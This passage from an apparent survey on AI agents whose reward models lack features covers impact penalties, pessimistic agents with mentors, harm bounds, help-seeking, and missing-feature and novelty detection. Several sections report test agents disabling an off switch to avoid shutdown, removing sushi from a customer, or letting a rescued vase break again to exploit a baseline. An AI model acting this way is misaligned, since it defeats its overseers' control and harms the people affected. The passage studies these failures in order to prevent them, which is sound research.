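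Suppose a person cares about certain features of a trajectory, λ(ξ), and values the trajectory at w·λ(ξ). She sees only an observation o, such as a video, and forms a belief ε(o) about how strongly each feature is present. Her feedback is then w·ε(o). Nobody can write down her features or beliefs exactly, so an engineer supplies a substitute with its own features λ′(ξ) and beliefs ε′(o). The substitute *covers* the person's model if, for every set of weights w she might have, there is a w′ such that

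w′·λ′(ξ) = w·λ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ

w′·ε′(o) = w·ε(o) for every observation o

This condition means that the substitute can express any values she might hold, together with the feedback she would give if she held them. The substitute meets the condition if a fixed table of numbers A translates the engineer's features into hers, so that λ(ξ) = Aλ′(ξ) and ε(o) = Aε′(o), because the weights w′ = Aᵀw then satisfy both equations. The substitute may contain any number of extra features, as long as a weighted sum of its features can reproduce each of hers.

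Covering ensures that the right values are among the candidates. The substitute must also be *complete* to single them out. In the simplest case, this means the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features people believe they see in the observations. Their feedback on the observations then determines the value of every trajectory.

The lava example with three colours shows how these conditions differ. The colour model was complete because the familiar terrains fixed all its weights. It did not cover Alice's values, however, because it forced the value of lava to be +0.5. Adding a heat reading that is 0 for the three familiar terrains and 1 for lava changes the value of lava to 0.5 plus the heat weight, which can be any number. The larger model covers Alice's values for these terrains but is no longer complete. A single judgement from Alice about lava would make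 it complete again.

A cautious agent is much better off with covering but not completeness than with the reverse. The colour model gave Rob a definite wrong answer. With the heat reading, Rob doesn't know the answer, and inverse reward design can handle that. Nobody had to name lava to give Rob this uncertainty, but somebody still has to show Alice a lava cell before Rob can learn what she thinks of it. Lang and Forré allow for simulated situations that probe people's opinions, and these could show Alice lava if someone thought to simulate it.

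Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. They cite research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity linearly into features that people can interpret. If the features people care about are among them, the required translation may exist. The missing feature would then come from the foundation model's training data. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical. Nobody has a full list of human features, so nobody can check directly that a representation covers them.

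### When old features stop applying

A broader representation may also split a feature that Alice thought of as one thing. Suppose everything Rob labelled as grass on her test site was both green and alive. Rob later comes to a field of artificial turf. Alice's penalty of −0.2 applies to the turf if she was thinking of how the robot looks on a green lawn, but not if she was thinking of damage to the plants.

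Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where features that worked in one setting no longer go together or lose their meaning in another. He calls the task of extending a concept, or a value attached to it, to the new setting "concept extrapolation". The question of how to extend it arises in the new environment, so nobody has to have foreseen it. The Lavaland test with two sensors was a small case of splintering, which the agent could handle because the sensors were already separate features. If Rob has only one feature for grass, Rob must first discover that green and alive are different things.

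Concept extrapolation can help with a new hazard if the hazard threatens something Alice has already valued. If she had penalised dents from collisions, Rob might extend the penalty to melting, since both damage the robot. If her reward depended only on speed and grass, neither would give Rob a reason to think lava is bad.

### The cost of a larger space

More features give a learner more ways to explain the same evidence, including wrong ones. Suppose Alice compares pairs of routes, and each irrelevant feature is equally likely to favour either route in a pair. After n comparisons, the chance that one such feature accounts for all her choices, whether as something good or something bad, is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. These invented numbers show how the problem grows:

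| Irrelevant features | Chance that at least one fits five comparisons | Comparisons needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 8 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 12 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 19 |

The objection is right that a larger space needs more human information, but only modestly more in this example. Going from 4 irrelevant features to 10,000 takes 11 more comparisons. The calculation assumes that Alice makes no mistakes and that the features vary independently, and the second assumption often fails in practice. If a floor is always both red and hot, no number of comparisons on such floors will show which property she dislikes.

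Bobu and colleagues met this problem with their robot arm. The full description of the arm and nearby objects contained 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and their networks often picked up accidental correlations. They cut the description to 36 numbers, but the problem still noticeably affected two of the six features they tried to teach. They got better results by training on either the positions or the orientations alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the learned feature worse. Peng and colleagues' tests in the small Lavaland give similar evidence, since learning directly from positions did no better than picking a trajectory at random.

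Computation can also limit the number of features. Merker and colleagues consider every possible set of neglected features, which means 256 sets for 8 features but about a million billion for 50. They therefore have to start with a short list, and an unfamiliar hazard is among the things most likely to be left off.

The harm a spurious feature does depends on how the agent uses it. The experiments with taught features and with ALGAE produced a single reward, so an accidental correlation could send the robot the wrong way. An agent that keeps every reward that fits the evidence would become uncertain about both the real feature and the spurious one. This is safer, but the uncertainty adds up across features. If an unfamiliar route differs from a familiar one by one unit in each of 100 untested features, and each weight has an independent standard deviation of 1, the difference in reward between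 the routes has a standard deviation of 10. Rob would then have reason to avoid almost anything new, whether or not it was dangerous.

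## Proposals that do not require a reward for the hazard

A larger feature space helps Rob assign a value to lava, or at least be uncertain about its value. Other researchers accept that an agent will meet things it cannot value and look for rules that keep it safe anyway. For example, the agent might avoid changes it cannot undo, or ask a person before acting in an unfamiliar situation. These rules do not require a reward for the hazard, but each relies on some other assumption.

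Three invented hazards help compare the rules. In each, Rob can take a shortcut that saves four steps at 0.1 reward each, or 0.4 in total, and its reward function doesn't penalize taking it. In the first, the shortcut crosses lava, which ruins Rob's motors soon after it reaches the target. (If the lava stopped Rob sooner, Rob would lose the reward for arriving and would already have a reason to go around.) In the second, Rob pushes a wheelchair out of the way and leaves it beyond its owner's reach, although Rob could put it back in six steps. In the third, Rob lights a gas heater to dry a floor faster, as it has safely done many times, but this time the flue is blocked and the house fills with carbon monoxide, which Rob's sensors can't detect.

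### Keeping options open

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward − λ × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had not interfered, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would prevent the agent from making an omelette because it would have to break eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty is small enough that the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it will not break a vase to save a few seconds.

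One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This has an obvious flaw. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and the next hundred vases cost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at all the states the agent might want to reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

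In a world without chance, the reachability of a state is γᴺ, where N is the fewest steps needed to reach it and γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, every state the agent can eventually reach has a reachability of 1, so only irreversible changes incur a penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tried both measures in a small gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box sideways. Both moves are strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler measure penalised them equally, so the agent took the shortest path. With relative reachability, it took the longer path, because pushing the box into a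 corner makes many more states unreachable.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. A different problem arises if the agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

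In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalised only once for each effect, when it causes it, and has no reason to undo a rescue. Some effects take time to appear, such as those of placing an intact vase on the belt, so the agent has to compare predictions of how the world would develop after its action and after doing nothing. When Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three tests.

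### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues also replaced reachable states with attainable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task reward. For each of these, Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could still collect after taking action a, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent pays for any change in these amounts compared with doing nothing:

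total reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

The division expresses the penalty as a fraction of everything the agent could have achieved, so an action that left the agent unable to achieve anything would have a penalty of exactly λ.

The auxiliary rewards need not include the correct one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 rewards, but five were enough. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same conditions. For example, breaking a machine in a factory interferes with every product made with it. An agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can therefore usually pursue the correct goal once its designers provide it.

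The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because an agent that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Timing can still weaken the protection. Suppose an agent can disable its switch in either of its first two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is based on a difference of only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. The agent avoids this error if it predicts what happens when it continues to do nothing.

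With this correction, attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. An agent without a penalty pushed a box into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. Turner and colleagues observe that their agent, unlike agents in the assistance games Carey criticised, does not need a correct model of human rewards to accept shutdown.

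These results show what the penalties reward, but not how an agent would treat a hazard it had never encountered. Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents for 10,000 episodes in the same small worlds where they tested them, so the agents could learn about the corner by pushing boxes into it. For each world and penalty, the researchers also chose the λ that scored best on the designer's true preferences, a score nobody can compute when the designer has forgotten a hazard. Turner and colleagues used one default λ of 0.67 for their comparison, but gave their planning agents perfect models of each world.

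*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions. Its method adjusts λ while the agent is working and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The adjustment needs feedback about which outcomes were undesirable, and the limit doesn't rule out a disaster the first time the agent encounters lava.

### Expecting the worst from anything new

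An agent can calculate an impact penalty only if it can predict the effects of its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is unsure of those effects. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of world-models, each of which predicts its observations and rewards after any history of actions. It considers only the most probable models, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed a threshold α, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

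Rob's worst-case planning works in much the same way with reward weights, and fails when every candidate gives the harmful plan a good score. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by including an altered copy of the true model for every event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise from the agent's history, which is a very large class. Each copy makes the same predictions as the true model until its event happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever, so no evidence from before the event can favour one over the other. While the agent keeps the copy, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, hands the decision to a mentor, which can be a person or a program already known to be safe.

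No one has to name the event or explain why it is bad. The guarantee for an event that has never happened is

chance that the agent never causes it first ≥ 1 − (1 − α) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the doomed copy divided by w. Suppose w is 0.1 and c is 0.001. To make the chance at least 99%, the agent has to keep models that hold 99.9999% of the probability. If the doomed copy is less probable, the agent has to keep even more. So designers don't need to describe a catastrophe, but whether a given α covers it depends on a prior probability they may not know. They can improve the odds by letting the mentor act for a while first, which usually raises the probability of the true model.

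Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also learns from its mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

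These results assume that the agent's models include the true environment and that its models of the mentor include the true mentor policy. The guarantee about new events does not rule out the mentor causing them. Cohen and Hutter describe an ideal agent, whose calculations are feasible only with very simple sets of models.

### An upper bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use uncertainty about the world for a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if the chance of harm may be too high. The guardrail considers several possible theories of the world, without knowing which one is right. If it follows the majority, it can miss a harm that only the right theory predicts. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory avoids this, but gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a well-supported one.

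Their rule takes both plausibility and danger into account. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm as the bound. These numbers are invented:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
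| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm over the theories is 3.6%. The rule selects B and gives a bound of 20%, while the most alarming theory gives 90%. If C is true, 20% is far too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations come independently from one fixed source, the true theory gains probability as evidence accumulates, and after some finite number of observations the bound is never below the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations that takes.

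The proposal also assumes that the true theory has nonzero prior probability and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. Designers don't have to write down a safety rule, but they need a source of data that carries information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

If Rob had a rule to ask Alice whenever a situation looked unfamiliar, it would ask her about lava even when its candidate rewards all recommended the same route. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when such a rule can guarantee safety.

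In each round of their model, the agent sees an input, such as a set of sensor readings, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, and multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all the rounds. The agent never observes a payoff. It has to learn from the mentor's actions, on the assumption that similar situations call for similar behaviour. If x is the current input and x′ is one where the mentor has shown what to do, then

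payoff lost in x by copying the mentor's action from x′ ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The agent can do without a reward if it knows that copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation is almost as safe as asking again. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.

Even this assumption isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets the right action for each separately, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two actions, inputs are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, and L is 1. A wrong action then adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Over a million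 rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrongly in half of them, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that ordinary methods could learn it if mistakes were recoverable. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights by querying the mentor at random times. Before acting, it looks for earlier inputs where the mentor took the action it is about to take. If none is close enough to the current input, it queries the mentor. Over time, the share of rounds with a query falls to zero, as does the agent's regret, which is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own.

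These guarantees can take many rounds to become useful. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of values in each input. With two values, halving the bound takes 32 times as many rounds. With 50, as in the harder Lavaland tests, halving it takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent may do much better where only a few values matter.

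The theorem also compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't count the harm done when the agent's choices lead it into situations the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn to act well while asking few questions if it has only one attempt and some of its actions are irreversible.

### Five methods and three hazards

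The verdicts below are worked out for the invented hazards, and nobody has tested the five methods on them.

| Method | What it needs | Lava | Wheelchair | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Correct predictions of what actions do, and a sensible baseline | Avoids it | Little or no penalty | No penalty |
| Attainable utility preservation | The same, and a set of other goals | Avoids it | Very small penalty | No penalty |
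| Pessimism with a mentor | The true world among its models, and a mentor it can trust | Avoids it or defers, if α is high enough | Avoids it or defers, if α is high enough | No protection, because lighting heaters has a precedent |
| Bound on harm | The true theory among its hypotheses, and data about harm | Blocks it if the data bear on lava | Blocks it if the definition of harm includes it | Estimates only the general risk of heaters |
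| Asking when unfamiliar | A useful measure of similarity, a competent mentor, and a learnable policy | Asks if lava looks unfamiliar | Asks if the situation looks unfamiliar | Doesn't ask |

The two penalties deal well with lava that destroys Rob, provided Rob can predict the damage. Suppose a typical state is ten steps away. Crossing the lava makes almost every state unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is nearly 0.9, and a λ of about 0.5 is enough to outweigh the 0.4 that the shortcut saves. Attainable utility preservation with a λ of 0.67 gives a weighted penalty of nearly 0.67. But if Rob's model treats lava as dirt, Rob predicts no loss of options, so neither penalty applies.

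Hadfield-Menell made the same distinction in his interview with Filan, saying that a method like relative reachability would avoid lava if the effects of entering it made it bad, but not if the designers had merely left its badness out of the objective. In Filan's variant, where lava only makes the robot too hot to touch, the robot cools down again and loses hardly any options, so the penalty is small or zero. Inverse reward design can make the robot avoid lava even when its effects are entirely reversible, as long as some candidate reward penalises it.

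The harm bound can fail on lava even after unlimited data. Suppose two theories agree about everything Rob has observed and differ only about lava, which was absent. The first has a probability of 99% and predicts a 1% chance of harm. The second has a probability of 1% and predicts a 90% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.0099 and 0.009, so the rule selects the first theory and gives a bound of 1%. More data from places without lava would never change this. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring theories to predict different observations, but a forgotten hazard is likely to produce one. A pessimistic agent with α set at 99.9% would keep both theories and plan for the worse one.

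For the wheelchair, both penalties depend on how easily Rob could put it back, not on whether Rob does. With γ at 1, relative reachability imposes no penalty. With γ at 0.99 and six steps needed to put the chair back, the penalty is at most about 0.06, so λ would have to be about 7 for the penalty to outweigh the saving of 0.4. Attainable utility preservation hardly does better with an auxiliary reward for keeping the wheelchair within its owner's reach. Rob could still collect about 244 of the 250 points available under that reward, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty would be only 0.016.

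A mentor is more useful here, because a person may know that the owner needs her wheelchair. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the sum of payoffs, so their method can also cover harms that are not catastrophes. But the guarantee only limits regret relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would also have pushed the chair aside, Rob could do the same without incurring any regret. The method also assumes that situations with similar readings are similarly safe. Thin ice that looks almost like solid ground would require a very large L, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L.

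In the carbon monoxide case, Rob's readings are the same whether the flue is blocked or clear. Both penalties are zero if Rob's model predicts the usual result. Asking for help fails because the situation looks familiar, and a mentor who saw only Rob's readings would light the heater too. Cohen and Hutter's agent might have avoided lighting a heater or deferred to its mentor the first time, but it has lit heaters many times before.

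Bengio and colleagues' guardrail can do slightly more, because a theory may include causes that nobody observes. The guardrail might predict from general knowledge that one lighting in 10,000 releases a dangerous amount of gas. It can't predict which one, so it has to allow or block them all unless Rob gets a carbon monoxide alarm.

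## Whether an agent can tell that its features are incomplete

Most of the remedies described so far need a signal to trigger them. The robot arm that learned features from traces asked for traces only after a push that its existing features explained badly. An agent with a mentor asks for help only when a situation looks unfamiliar. The spread of the candidate rewards can't provide this signal, because it can be small both when a feature is missing and when the answer is well known. The two remaining sources of evidence are people's behavior and the agent's own sensor readings.

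### Orders that no reward explains

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows the reward weights, and the robot infers them from her orders. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake. A larger β means her orders are noisier, the reverse of its meaning in inverse reward design. If the robot's model is right, acting on its average estimate of the weights earns at least as much reward, on average, as obeying every order, because the robot learns to correct her mistakes.

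In the basic experiment, the robot chose among 10 actions, each with 10 features, with β set to 2 and the weights and features drawn at random. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong number of features. With surplus features, it was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, and it still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. With missing features, it disobeyed more than it should have and could earn less than the one that always obeyed. It mistook some orders for errors when they served purposes its features didn't cover.

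Some orders are evidence by themselves that the agent's features are incomplete. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under weights w₁ and w₂, the actions score −(w₁ + w₂), 0 and w₁ + w₂. The third action scores highest if the sum of the weights is positive, the first scores highest if it is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. No weights make the second action better than both others, so a person who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something the features leave out, such as whether a route crosses wet cement.

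Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. Their robot picks the weights under which the person's orders were most probable. After a single order, it will obey if any weights make that order the best action, because scaling those weights up brings its probability close to 1. So if the features are right, the robot should agree with nearly every order considered alone. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and counts how many pass this check. If too few pass, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot earned more reward than the original robot when features were missing and did as well when none were missing.

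The test depends on how many features the robot has compared with the number of actions. A robot with one feature can explain only orders for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature. If the person cares about other things, about eight in ten of her orders will look inexplicable. But with nine or more features drawn at random, each of ten actions is best under some set of weights. A robot with nine of the ten features would therefore pass the test every time, even if the tenth mattered most to her. (This follows from the geometry of the experiment and is not a result that Milli and colleagues report.)

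With very few features, the robot can make the opposite error, concluding that a feature is missing when it has them all. The test assumes that inexplicable orders are rare when the features are right, but a careless person might often order an action between the two extremes.

### A push away from the body

Corrections can provide similar evidence. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for that distance, but it does have one for the distance to the table. Because her push also unintentionally lowers the arm slightly, the robot wrongly learns that she wants it to carry things closer to the table.

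Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't prevent this mistake. As Bobu and colleagues put it, such methods consider which hypothesis is correct and not whether any of them is. Their remedy uses the effort that people put into a correction. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push:

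β = k / (2 × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which she can push, and a high β again means that the robot understands the person well. These invented pushes have two directions, so k is 2:

| Push | Sideways | Down | Smallest push with the same effect on height | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from her body | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Towards the table | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

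The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature in its model, and it learns less when that probability is low. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this conversion by having 12 people push a robot arm to correct a given feature, then calculating β with and without that feature in the robot's model. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature.

Another 12 people took part in a test of the learning itself. The arm carried a cup too high above the table in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each kind, the robot had the feature participants were correcting. When it lacked the feature, adjusting for confidence brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target. When it had the feature, the adjustment made no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the adjustment, but they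 did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

That last result makes sense because the adjustment stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't reveal what the person meant. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), also by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, suggests that a robot assisting someone may discard a correction it can't explain and carry on. This could be disastrous if the person was steering the robot away from a forgotten hazard, since the correction may be the only warning. When a person and robot are working together, the paper suggests that the robot stop and ask.

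### When a wrong feature explains the input

The follow-up paper also applies the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot considers 19 combinations of weights and 9 levels of β from 0.01 to 100, and calculates the probability of every pairing. If the most probable β is low for every combination of weights, the robot can report that it doesn't understand.

Twelve people moved the arm from a cupboard shelf to a table, carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues compared four cases:

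| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Low confidence for some demonstrations, but high confidence that others were about the laptop |
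| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, the method failed. From the new starting position, some people's routes kept the cup away from both their body and the laptop. The robot had a feature that fitted those routes well, so it had no sign that another feature was missing. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence fell again, because other people had ignored the laptop.

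In the fourth case, the robot had the right feature but a poor model of the people. The best route by its formula was to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like a noisy attempt at this route. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave.

They think the greatest limitation is that a robot with many possible rewards can nearly always find one that fits a demonstration. A single demonstration therefore reveals little, and the robot needs many varied ones to rule out every wrong explanation. This complicates the advice from Milli and colleagues to err on the side of more features. Extra features make a robot less likely to lack the one that matters, but they also make it harder to detect when that feature is missing.

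### Misjudging what the person could have done

A choice is informative only relative to its alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about those alternatives. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper one beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

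If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can easily detect its mistake, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then revert to some safe behaviour. They therefore study only the cases in which the person chose an option the robot expected.

They simulated these cases in four gridworlds with lava, sorting the mistakes into five classes by how the real options and the robot's assumed options overlapped. The median loss of reward was zero in every class, so a typical mistake did no harm. But in one class, the robot assumed there was a better option than any the person had, and the person had options that the robot didn't know about. The average loss in that class was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, compared with averages of 0.23 or less in the two most similar classes. The person's choice could be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, she chose the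 less bad of two poor routes through lava, and the robot concluded that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava.

Freedman and colleagues name proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback with an unstated set of alternatives. In inverse reward design, the divisor Z(w) contains that set, because it sums over every proxy that Alice could have written. Suppose her software offers just two presets, one of which sends Rob over 5 grass cells on the test site and the other over 8. She dislikes grass, so she picks the first. If Rob thinks the alternative would have crossed no grass at all, it reaches the opposite conclusion. This invented calculation uses a β of 1 and allows only −1 or +1 for the grass weight, with equal prior probability:

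| Grass cells crossed under the two proxies Rob considers | What Rob infers from her choice of 5 |
|---|---|
| 5 or 8 (correct) | She dislikes grass, at odds of 20 to 1 |
| 5 or 0 (mistaken) | She likes grass, at odds of 148 to 1 |

Rob is more certain when it is wrong. Measuring confidence wouldn't help here, because a liking for grass explains her choice perfectly well.

### Why a single proxy reward raises no alarm

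The tests described so far all check for human input that contradicts the robot's model. Inverse reward design usually starts from a single proxy reward, and a proxy that Alice wrote in terms of Rob's features can't contradict the model. Whatever weights she chose, the behaviour they produce on the test site scores best under those same weights, so the proxy itself is always a candidate that explains her choice. Rob would be confident that it understood her even if she had left out nearly everything she cares about.

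Lavaland's classifier test is a partial exception, because Alice's proxy used labels that no weighted sum of Rob's readings could reproduce, and Rob could have noticed the poor fit. But the fit was poor even on the training map, which had no lava. Rob could therefore have learned from it that he and Alice described terrain differently, but not that there was a hazard.

Contradictions between proxies can suggest that a feature is missing. Suppose Alice writes a separate proxy for each of two sites. Under the first proxy, Rob crosses a red floor, and under the second it goes a long way round an identical-looking red floor, which Alice knows is heated. If Rob can perceive colour but not heat, no single weight for red explains both proxies, so Rob has reason to suspect a missing feature. The divide-and-conquer method described earlier already collects proxies from several environments, so it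 could be adapted to look for such conflicts. It would still find none if no site contained the hazard or anything else that made the missing feature matter.

Once Rob is at work, Alice can contradict its model by intervening. Suppose Rob's only feature is the number of steps, and she orders it to take the eight-step detour instead of the four-step route through lava. Milli and colleagues' test would not flag this order, because a reward for extra steps would explain it. Rob would have to compare the order with what it learned in training, where Alice's proxy penalized steps. The order would then look very strange, and Rob could take it as a sign that a feature was missing. As with feature teaching, this works only if Alice is watching.

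### Recognising novelty from the inputs alone

An agent that monitors its sensor readings doesn't have to wait for a person to intervene. *Out-of-distribution detection* means deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. It doesn't require a reward, so it can work even when every reward gives the wrong answer.

In the three-colour version of Lavaland, Rob had no doubt that lava was worth +0.5. But lava's colour, (1, 0, 0), is 0.59 from dirt's, the nearest familiar colour, while dirt and grass are only 0.44 apart. If individual cells stay within about 0.1 of their terrain's usual colour, Rob can easily tell that lava is new. Similarly, the cleaning robot described earlier can recognise that it has never used both products together, however confident it is that the mixture earns more reward.

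A detector must learn to recognize novel inputs from familiar examples alone, which makes the task harder than ordinary classification. Fang, Li and colleagues (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022) call the task learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as its training data grows, for every pair of familiar and novel sources within a specified range.

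They prove that the task isn't learnable if the range includes every possible pair. The difficulty comes from inputs that either source could have produced. Suppose snow over thin ice sometimes gives the same readings as snow over solid ground. The detector makes the fewest errors by accepting those readings as familiar if thin ice is rare, or by flagging them if thin ice is common. Training data from solid ground can't show how common thin ice will be.

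Fang and colleagues also prove that the task can remain unlearnable even when the two sources never produce the same input, at least for detectors of limited complexity. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend the impossibility results to AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one. AUC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, so choosing a better threshold wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

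Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that removing the limit on the detector's complexity doesn't help. Any finite set of familiar examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and novel inputs. They also show that the task becomes learnable if every novel input is more than some known distance from every input the familiar source can produce. A detector can then accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject all others. This detector never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. The task also becomes learnable if the familiar and novel sources don't overlap and the probabilities of inputs from one of them vary smoothly.

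The gap assumption can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose that each reading lies between 0 and 1, familiar inputs fill the whole range, and the gap is 0.1. To cover the familiar inputs, the detector needs at least 32 examples if each input has two readings, and more than 10⁶² if each has 50. This is a worst case, because real data usually occupy a tiny part of the possible range.

These theorems don't show that detection fails in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, although they expect no single algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because the data in common benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap. A forgotten hazard may not have these properties.

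### How well current detectors work

Modern detectors often use a foundation model's internal representation of an input instead of the raw readings. A common measure of their performance is FPR95, the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A lower figure is better.

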